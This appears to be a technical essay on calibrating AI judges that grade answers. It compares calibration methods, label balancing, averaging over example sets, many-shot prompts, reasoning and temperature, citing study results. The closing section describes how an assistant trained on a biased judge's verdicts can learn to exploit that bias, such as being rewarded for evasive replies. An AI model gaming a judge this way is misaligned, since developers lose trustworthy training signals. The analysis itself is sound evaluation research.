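Batch calibration assumes that an unbiased judge would give approval and rejection equal probability on average. That assumption fails whenever most of the cases deserve the same verdict. If a batch averages 0.75 for approval because most of its answers are acceptable, a case at 0.7 becomes a rejection:

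$$\frac{0.7/0.75}{0.7/0.75 + 0.3/0.25} \approx 0.44 .$$

The method uses the average probability in a batch as its cut-off, so it approves at least one case and rejects at least one unless all the probabilities are equal. If a batch contained ten acceptable answers, five at 0.8 and five at 0.7, the method would reject the five at 0.7. It would also approve at least one of ten forged nursing references if their probabilities differed.

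This would be awkward in AI feedback because a cut-off based on recent answers would rise as training improves the assistant, even though a larger share of its answers should deserve approval. The judge would be grading answers relative to each other, which may suit a developer who only wants to rank them but not one who wants to enforce a principle.

It is hard to calibrate from a batch's average log-odds because that average is the sum of two unknowns, the average merit of the cases and the lean due to the prompt. An unbiased judge scoring mostly good answers can produce exactly the same probabilities as a lenient judge scoring a mixed batch. Running the batch with two example sets would show the difference between their leans, but not which lean is closer to zero.

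If acceptable and unacceptable cases form two separate clusters of probabilities, calibration can place the cut-off between them, however many cases each cluster contains. Zhou and colleagues tested a method of this kind, prototypical calibration, which fits one bell curve per label, and found it unstable. On QNLI, the smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17.7 points across example sets, compared with 1.8 for batch calibration, and the method needed more than 500 unlabelled cases to become stable. Moral cases would probably be harder still, because borderline cases fall between the clusters.

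Zhou and colleagues also used labelled cases to choose how strongly to apply the batch correction. They multiplied it by $\gamma$, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full one. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but on one paraphrase task accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.3%. A model that judges moral questions would need labelled cases on which people agree, because otherwise whoever labels them decides how lenient the model becomes.

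Contextual calibration estimates the judge's lean toward a verdict from a content-free input such as "N/A" rather than from real cases, so the base rate of verdicts in those cases doesn't affect the estimate. It assumes that the judge should give each verdict equal probability on that input. Both this method and calibration on real cases can also remove a lean that the prompt's author intended, or one that reflects the real mix of past decisions.

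### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested the older methods more widely, on 279 tasks and ten open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. Half of the models were instruction-tuned. They measured the lean itself as well as accuracy. For a judge with two verdicts, their bias score is

$$\left|\frac{\bar p_{\text{good}} + \bar p_{\text{bad}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right| ,$$

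where $\bar p_{\text{good}}$ is the average probability of approval for acceptable cases and $\bar p_{\text{bad}}$ the average for unacceptable ones. Averaging the two groups separately prevents a high base rate from looking like a lean. Their other measure compares accuracy between labels, and is high when a model does well on one label and badly on another.

Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed when instruction-tuned models were given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that these models seldom see the placeholders or scrambled words used for calibration during instruction tuning, so their responses to them are a poor guide to how they treat real inputs.

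They propose using the worked examples themselves. Leave-one-out calibration removes one example from the prompt, asks the model to classify it with the help of the others, and repeats this for every example. Let $p^{i}(y)$ be the resulting probability of verdict $y$ for example $i$, and $\mathcal D_v$ the set of examples labelled $v$. With two verdicts, the estimated lean is

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_v|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_v} p^{i}(y).$$

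Suppose a prompt has three examples labelled as approvals and one labelled as a rejection. When each is left out of the prompt and judged, the approvals get approval probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the rejection gets 0.55. The averages for the two labels are 0.85 and 0.55, so the cut-off becomes their midpoint, 0.70. A plain average of the four would be 0.775, because it would count the larger number of approvals as part of the judge's lean toward approval.

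Removing an example also changes the label balance, but these changes average out. The full prompt has three approvals and one rejection, so approvals lead by two. They lead by one without one of the approvals and by three without the rejection, and the average of those two leads is also two. If every example has equal weight, the method therefore measures roughly the right lean. However, half of the estimate comes from the single rejection, so the cut-off will be too high if that case is borderline.

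With 8 or 16 examples, leave-one-out calibration beat both older methods by a wide margin on accuracy and bias, including in instruction-tuned models. With four examples, it was often only about as good as the better of the two. On some tasks, accuracy still differed greatly between labels after calibration. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to write more than the usual handful of examples and trust the examples' labels.

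Reif and Schwartz also varied the balance of labels among eight examples on 197 two-label tasks. Bias and performance changed little unless the minority label had one example or none. This seems to conflict with the result for the video-question judge, whose acceptance rate rose sharply when three of its four examples were approvals.

The averaging may explain part of the conflict. For each task, the researchers used two sets of examples, each with a different majority label, and averaged the results for each degree of imbalance. Suppose a model already leans towards "yes" by 0.10. If a majority of "yes" examples adds 0.08 and a majority of "no" examples subtracts 0.08, the bias scores are 0.18 and 0.02, which still average 0.10. In such a task, the average rises only once the effect of the examples exceeds the model's existing lean. So moderate imbalance didn't increase bias on average,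 but it may still have shifted verdicts on individual tasks.

These models date from 2023, and Reif and Schwartz did not test the largest ones available at the time. Their results are still more relevant to current judges than the original GPT-3 experiments, because nearly all judges are now instruction-tuned.

### Judges that compare two answers

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction for judges that choose the better of two answers but favour a position on the page or a letter such as A. The correction does not address the effects of worked examples.

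The method uses the fact that an unbiased judge's probabilities must be related in known ways. For comparison $i$, let $s_{i0}$ be the probability of choosing A in the original layout. Let $s_{i1}$ be that probability after the two answers swap places but keep their letters, and $s_{i2}$ the probability after they swap letters. Without bias, $s_{i1}$ would equal $s_{i0}$, and $s_{i2}$ would equal $1-s_{i0}$. CalibraEval looks for a function $g$ that brings the corrected probabilities as close to this as possible, by minimising

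$$\sum_i \left[g(s_{i0})+g(s_{i2})-1\right]^2+\left[g(s_{i0})-g(s_{i1})\right]^2-\lambda\left[g(s_{i0})-g(s_{i2})\right]^2 .$$

The first two terms penalise inconsistency. The last, with $\lambda = 0.5$, prevents the useless solution in which $g$ returns 0.5 for everything. The function must also preserve order, so that a higher original probability never becomes a lower corrected one. The algorithm needs no human labels; it sorts all the observed probabilities, adjusts the steps between them to minimise the sum, and interpolates for new cases.

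The researchers tested six judges on three benchmarks. They also applied contextual and domain-context calibration, so the study tests these older methods on actual judges. The table measures consistency rather than agreement with people, using the average kappa, multiplied by 100, between a judge's verdicts before and after the swaps.

| Judge | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | CalibraEval |
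|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration made all six judges less consistent, and domain-context calibration did the same to the three that were initially most consistent. CalibraEval made all six more consistent, though GPT-4o improved by only 0.4 points. It also slightly raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, for example from 65.3% to 67.1% for ChatGPT. An instruction to avoid position bias and be as objective as possible lowered consistency in five of the six judges.

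CalibraEval doesn't transfer easily to a moral judge that approves or rejects single answers. The algorithm locates the neutral point using the fact that swapping two answers should reverse the chosen letter, but a single answer has nothing to swap with. It could instead require the verdict to stay the same when the worked examples are reordered, but a judge that approves everything also meets that requirement. Because $g$ preserves order, CalibraEval, like the simpler methods, can remove a general preference for A but not one that appears only in some comparisons.

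### Calibrating a judge with mostly approvals

Ahmad and colleagues leave the calibration of their lenient judge to future work. The tests by Li, Chen and colleagues concern the order and letters of the answers, so they don't fill this gap.

That judge's errors on NExT-QA allow a rough forecast of calibration's effect. Suppose the unbalanced examples shifted the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, and the log-odds follow a logistic distribution. Raising the cut-off until the judge accepted as many answers as humans did would then leave about 31 errors of each kind, instead of 66 false approvals and 7 false rejections. The total would fall from 73 to 62, almost exactly the judge's total when its examples were one approval and three rejections.

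Even ideal calibration would therefore leave most of the errors in place, because this judge was bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration would fix the leniency, which matters if the verdicts are used for training. But to find the right cut-off, the developer would need human labels to estimate the human acceptance rate.

### Judges that reason first or hide their probabilities

All these methods need the probability of each verdict. A judge that writes out its reasoning first still has one, but it may be of little use. If $r$ is the reasoning, the overall chance of approval is

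$$P(\text{approve}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{approve}\mid x,r).$$

Once the judge has written that the message deceives the friend's wife, the probability of "reject" is likely to be close to 1. If the log-odds are −6, a correction of one unit in either direction doesn't change the verdict. The worked examples may have affected the verdict earlier, by influencing which arguments the judge wrote, and the probability of the final word doesn't show this. A content-free input is also less useful, because the judge can reason that there is nothing to assess.

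The developer can instead estimate the overall chance of approval by running the judge many times and counting approvals. This also works for commercial models that hide their probabilities, if the temperature is above zero so the verdicts can vary. It is expensive because each case needs many runs. If the true chance is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.10 with 24 runs and 0.05 with 100, so distinguishing 0.6 from a cut-off of 0.7 takes about 100 runs.

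### Correcting the acceptance rate instead

Sometimes a developer only needs to know what share of answers is acceptable, not which ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct the estimate of this share using only the judge's verdicts and a sample of human-labelled cases. The correction therefore also works for judges that reason before giving a verdict or don't expose their probabilities.

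Let $\hat p$ be the judge's acceptance rate on new cases, $\hat q_1$ its sensitivity and $\hat q_0$ its specificity, both measured on the human-labelled sample. The estimated share of acceptable answers is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}.$$

The numerator removes the approvals expected if every answer were bad, and the denominator is the difference in approval rates between good and bad answers. When this difference is small, small errors in the other figures become large ones in the estimate. A rate $r$ measured on $k$ cases has a sampling variance of about $r(1-r)/k$. With $V$ for this variance and $D$ for the denominator above, the variance of the estimate is approximately

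$$\frac{V(\hat p)+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,V(\hat q_0)+\hat\theta^2\,V(\hat q_1)}{D^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of new cases for $\hat p$, the number of acceptable cases in the labelled sample for $\hat q_1$, and the number of unacceptable ones for $\hat q_0$.

On NExT-QA, the video-question judge whose examples were mostly approvals had a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 24.1%, so the formula's denominator is only 0.18. If this judge accepted 86% of a very large new batch, the formula would estimate that 56.5% were acceptable, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 82%. If people instead labelled 200 of the new answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 50% to 63%.

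Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one made by using the same number of human labels directly on the new cases. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

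The correction removed the bias in practice. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimated how often each of six models won its comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The uncorrected rates differed noticeably from the human result for all six, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

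The formula allows the share of acceptable answers to differ between the labelled sample and the new cases, so it avoids the base-rate problem of batch calibration. But it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and these depend on the worked examples. With one of the balanced sets, the video-question judge had a sensitivity of 68.1% and a specificity of 62.1%. A developer who measured these rates, then switched to the set with three approvals and saw the judge accept 86% of answers, would calculate that 159% of the answers were acceptable. A smaller change to the examples could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible, so developers need to measure both rates again for every new example set.

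The method also assumes that human labellers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. On moral cases, two groups of labellers could produce different estimates for the same judge and answers. The formula corrects only the total, not the individual verdicts, so an assistant trained on those verdicts would still be rewarded for each wrongly approved answer.

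## What do balancing, averaging, more examples and reasoning achieve?

A developer can also try to reduce the effects of worked examples without correcting the judge's probabilities. The simplest ways are to balance the verdicts among the examples, average over several example sets, add more examples, or have the judge reason before it answers. Most of the evidence comes from judges evaluating ordinary answers, though some includes safety questions.

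### Balancing the verdicts

The small judge prompt about the friend's affair already has two approvals and two rejections. Its author could list the surprise party and the dinner excuse first and put both rejections last without changing that balance. With the invented position weights used earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9) and a case that leans slightly towards approval ($c = 0.2$), the six possible orders give these results:

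| Order of verdicts | Pull of the examples | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve, reject, reject | −0.9 | 33.2% |
| Approve, reject, approve, reject | −0.7 | 37.8% |
| Reject, approve, approve, reject | −0.5 | 42.6% |
| Approve, reject, reject, approve | +0.5 | 66.8% |
| Reject, approve, reject, approve | +0.7 | 71.1% |
| Reject, reject, approve, approve | +0.9 | 75.0% |

None of these orders is neutral. Balancing removes the effect of having more examples of one verdict than the other, but not recency bias.

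*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) studied interview scoring with Llama models. One low-scoring, one medium-scoring and one high-scoring example raised agreement with the reference scores on one question from 0.215 to 0.363, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more. Using only high-scoring or only low-scoring examples worked less well. With four or five examples, agreement fell, and the models' scores leaned heavily towards the score of the last example. Some of the decline may be due to imbalance, because four or five examples can't be divided equally among three levels.

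A set of examples with equal numbers of each label can still make a judge stricter or more lenient. In the toxic-language experiment, a model's severity varied widely between sets with the same label balance.

Balancing also doesn't make a weak judge accurate. The video-question judge still made many errors with balanced examples, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend still checking it against human labels. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports that balanced examples barely improved most judges' agreement with humans. Its prompts had one example for each verdict, always a case on which the human evaluators agreed.

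### Averaging over example sets and orders

Suppose a developer measures the acceptance rate with $n$ independently drawn example sets and averages the results. If the rate has a standard deviation of $s$ across sets, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{s}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2 .$$

On NExT-QA, the video-question judge's acceptance rate had a standard deviation $s$ of 1.97 points across sets of four examples, leaving out the set with three approvals, and 6.81 points across single examples. Reaching a standard error of one point therefore takes 4 draws for sets of four examples and 47 for single examples. Ahmad and colleagues advise using at least four draws, but four draws of a single example still leave a standard error of 3.4 points.

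Putting the set with three approvals back raises the standard deviation for four examples to 11.8 points, and the number of draws needed to 141. Averaging therefore needs far fewer draws when lopsided sets are excluded. All these numbers are rough, because four or five draws give a poor estimate of $s$. If the rates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation, estimated at 6.81 points, could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points, which would require between 17 and nearly 400 draws.

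Averaging removes only what differs between the sets. Let $b$ be the average error over all the sets that the developer might draw. The expected squared error of the result is then

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n} .$$

Averaging over more draws reduces the error from variation between example sets, but not the bias the sets share. If every set has three approvals and one rejection, and this raises acceptance by 20 points on average, 47 draws produce a precise estimate that is 20 points too high. The same happens if the developer draws sets at random from an archive of mostly approvals. Averaging also doesn't remove bias that comes from the model itself or from the wording of the principle.

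Averaging over orders needs fewer prompts. In the log-odds formula, the four rotated orders proposed for the factorial experiment are enough to cancel recency bias in a balanced set. With three approvals and one rejection, the same orders would leave an average pull of +0.75, because rotation doesn't remove majority-label bias. A developer with labelled cases could instead search for a single good order, as *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) does for classification and mathematics.

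Averaging log-odds is better than counting verdicts. With the invented weights, the judge rejects any case whose own pull is between −0.9 and 0.9 when both rejection examples come last, and approves it when both approval examples do. Counting these two verdicts gives a tie, while averaging their log-odds recovers the case's own pull exactly. Evidence from scoring also favours keeping the probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's single most likely verdict with the average of all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

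Running the identical prompt several times is a different remedy, because it averages out jitter and nothing else. If a developer can afford $N$ runs per case and spreads them evenly over $k$ example sets, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $s^2$ is now the variance between sets for that case and $\sigma^2$ the variance between identical runs. The best use of a fixed budget is therefore a new example set for every run.

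In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of variation in judges that compare two answers. They tried two published methods of combining a judge's verdicts, PGED and TrustJudge. With PGED, doubling the number of runs cut disagreement between differently worded prompts from 18.3% to 11.0%, because most of it was random. With TrustJudge, most of the disagreement came from the wording, and extra runs barely changed it.

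### Adding more examples

Adding examples might dilute the influence of any one of them. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tested prompts with up to 512 examples. They had GPT-4o score another model's answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems on a 1-to-10 scale, then compared the scores from two runs. In a preliminary test without examples, nearly half of the scores differed. Agreement between runs rose with the number of examples, then stopped improving at 256 and 512. Adding examples that showed only a question and an answer, without an evaluation, made almost no difference.

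Agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores were right. GPT-4o wrote the evaluations in the examples itself, scoring those answers without any examples, so the prompts contained no outside standard. A judge that copied the most common score would also be more consistent between runs. The researchers found that the quality of the evaluations kept improving up to 512 examples, but they measured it by having GPT-4o choose between evaluations written with and without examples, and they had no human labels for comparison.

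Newer tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first few examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether judges could replace human annotators, giving them zero to fifteen random examples on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little beyond three to five examples, though two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a judge's scores matched the reference scores best with eight examples. On ordinary mathematics and science questions, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found no gain for GPT-4.1 from using 250 or 400 examples instead of eight. Its scores on three benchmarks changed by +0.6 to −4.0 points, and it made more formatting errors.

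More examples could either reduce or increase majority-label bias. If an author draws five examples at random from an evenly split pool, the share of approvals typically differs from 50% by about 22 percentage points, and one verdict outnumbers the other by about 2 examples. With 128 examples, the share typically differs from 50% by only about 4 points, but the surplus grows to about 11 examples. More examples would therefore reduce bias if the judge follows the share, but increase it if each example shifts the judge by a fixed amount toward that example's label. None of these studies varied the label balance of a long prompt, so they don't show which happens.

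### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with and without this "thinking" mode. The models chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They also gave the non-thinking models three, five or seven worked examples, or a rubric with detailed criteria.

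For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy over the four task categories by 10.5 points, and seven examples raised it by 4.5. Thinking used 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation of the plain prompt, compared with 7 to 9 times for the seven examples.

The results were different for safety questions, the category closest to moral judgment:

| Model | Plain prompt | Three examples | Seven examples | Rubric | Thinking |
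|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 47.8% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 71.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 84.2% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |

Examples worked better than thinking at every model size, and the first three provided most of the benefit. The rubric did best with the two larger models. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on a specific policy, which the rubric spells out, for instance by defining a proper refusal and penalising unnecessary ones. This is plausible, since a model can't work out a developer's policy by reasoning alone. The same would apply to a moral judge whose principle doesn't settle whether silence counts as deception.

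Jayarao and colleagues also ran six bias tests on the 4-billion-parameter model. They swapped the two answers, added a claim that most people preferred one of them, named the supposed author, mentioned an author's demographic group, inserted an irrelevant sentence, or made the worse answer longer. Thinking raised average consistency in every test, including from 83.4% to 91.3% when the answers were swapped and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer was made longer. None of the tests varied the order or label balance of worked examples, so they don't show whether thinking reduces those effects.

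Reasoning models are still biased in ways that researchers have tested. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve types of bias, none of which involved worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, had overall bias rates of 11.8% and 12.3%, compared with 12.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't.

Asking for a short explanation can make a judge less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested four judges, none of them a specialised reasoning model. When the judges explained their scores first, the probabilities became concentrated on fewer scores. In 30 of 40 comparisons that used average scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time, reached 79.3% on RewardBench without it and 72.7% with it. The smaller models did benefit from explaining when they had to name the better of two answers directly.

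Feng and colleagues tested thinking with and without worked examples, using Gemma 4 31B to judge 32 pairs of answers. Thinking raised jitter from 1.3% to 9.3% without examples and from 1.4% to 9.2% with three examples. It also lowered the estimated effect of rewording the prompt, although this reduction is uncertain with so few questions. If the reduction is real, thinking makes verdicts depend less on the prompt but vary more at random, and a developer can reduce random variation by averaging repeated runs. But every prompt with examples used the same three, including one that compared 4 and 5 as answers to 2 + 2. A thinking judge might treat such examples very differently from contested moral precedents.

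### Is a more stable judge a better one?

Lowering the temperature makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict when given the same prompt, but it can also make the verdict depend more on the prompt. Suppose one example set gives a case log-odds of 0.4 and another gives it −0.4. At temperature 1, the judge approves the case 60% of the time with the first set and 40% with the second. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 divides the log-odds by 0.2, which changes these rates to 88% and 12%. At temperature zero, the judge always approves with the first set and always rejects with the second. Between temperature 1 and temperature zero, jitter falls from 48% to zero, but the flip rate between the two sets rises from 52% to 100%.

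Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they reworded prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced jitter from 35.4% to 0.6%, but the variance in the model's verdicts due to wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. Without a correction for jitter, the estimated variance was 0.055 at both temperatures, which would have hidden the increase.

Whether decisions improved at temperature zero depended on how the researchers treated ties. The judge voted four times on each pair, using two wordings and both orders of the answers. At temperature zero, the share of two-against-two ties rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a tie counted as no decision and rose by 8.0 points if a coin flip settled it. Both estimates had wide intervals that included zero, but later runs on more items supported a gain of about 2.9 points with the coin flip. A developer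 who sends ties to a human reviewer might prefer temperature zero either way, because the judge made fewer wrong decisions.

Worked examples also made the same judge look more stable without making it more accurate. Feng and colleagues compared six paraphrases of the judging criterion with six prompts that each had three examples, one for each possible verdict (first answer, second answer or tie). With examples, variance between prompts fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but the effect of swapping the two answers rose from 0.098 to 0.167. The judge's votes also tied more often. Accuracy was 6.4 points lower if ties counted as failures and 1.9 points lower if a coin flip settled them, though the smaller drop could be chance. A developer who checked only whether the prompts agreed with each other would have preferred the ones with examples. If all six prompts with examples showed the verdicts in the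 same order, a shared recency bias could have added to the judge's preference for one position without making the prompts disagree.

Feng and colleagues use a simple model to explain how votes can become steadier but less useful. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time, wherever that answer appears. Four votes then give a correct majority in 47.5% of cases and a tie in 34.6%. Suppose instead that the judge always picks the right answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average accuracy across the two orders is still 60%, and the vote counts vary less from one set of four to the next, but only 36% of cases get a correct majority and 64% end in a tie.

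Voting is therefore not always worth the extra runs. In a test on 120 new items, a single run was about 2.5 points more accurate than four votes, averaged across eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule.

### What reaches a model trained on the verdicts

A lean in the judge affects training differently depending on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards. Suppose an assistant writes two replies to the friend's wife, one evasive and one honest, and the judge scores each by its log-odds of approval. If an example set adds the same amount $b$ to both scores, it cancels in the comparison:

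$$(\ell_{\text{honest}} + b) - (\ell_{\text{evasive}} + b) = \ell_{\text{honest}} - \ell_{\text{evasive}} .$$

It doesn't cancel if the developer rewards every reply that the judge approves. The scores below are invented.

| Effect of the examples | Evasive reply | Honest reply | Honest minus evasive | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 0.6 | +1.0 | Reject evasive, approve honest |
| Both scores rise by 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.0 | Approve both |
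| Only the evasive score rises, by 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Approve both |

In the second row, an assistant trained on comparisons would still learn to prefer the honest reply. One trained on approvals would earn the same reward for either reply, so it would learn nothing from the pair. In the last row, the examples have raised the score for evasion without changing the score for honesty, so even the comparison favours the evasive reply. A case-specific shift cancels if it depends only on the request, for example if mentioning a marriage lowers both scores equally, but not if it depends on what the reply says.

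The cancellation also requires the same example set for both replies. If the judge sees different sets, with leans $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference $b_1 - b_2$ remains in the comparison. The lean also cancels only in log-odds, not in probabilities. Log-odds scores of 1 and 2 correspond to 73% and 88%, a gap of 15 points. After a shift of +2, they correspond to 95% and 98%, a gap of 3 points. The ranking is the same, but if the size of the reward matters, the assistant gains much less by giving the better reply.

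Using only a judge's verdict or most likely score loses information, even when the judge isn't biased. When Wang and colleagues compared answers by their most likely scores on a nine-point scale, 17% of RewardBench pairs were tied with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the better answer still had the higher average score about 70% of the time. A judge with only two verdicts would presumably produce more ties.

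A judge that chooses between two replies has no acceptance rate for examples to inflate, and showing it each pair in both orders cancels a constant bias towards one letter or position. Ahmad and colleagues tested only a judge that assesses one answer at a time, so it is unknown whether lopsided examples have as strong an effect on one that compares two.

Training already averages over many thousands of verdicts, so independent random errors mostly make learning slower. A fixed example set is more dangerous because it biases every verdict in the same way, and the assistant can learn to exploit that bias. A developer could draw a new balanced set for each request and use it to judge all the replies to that request. This would keep each comparison fair and turn differences between sets into noise, but any bias common to all the sets would still affect the assistant.
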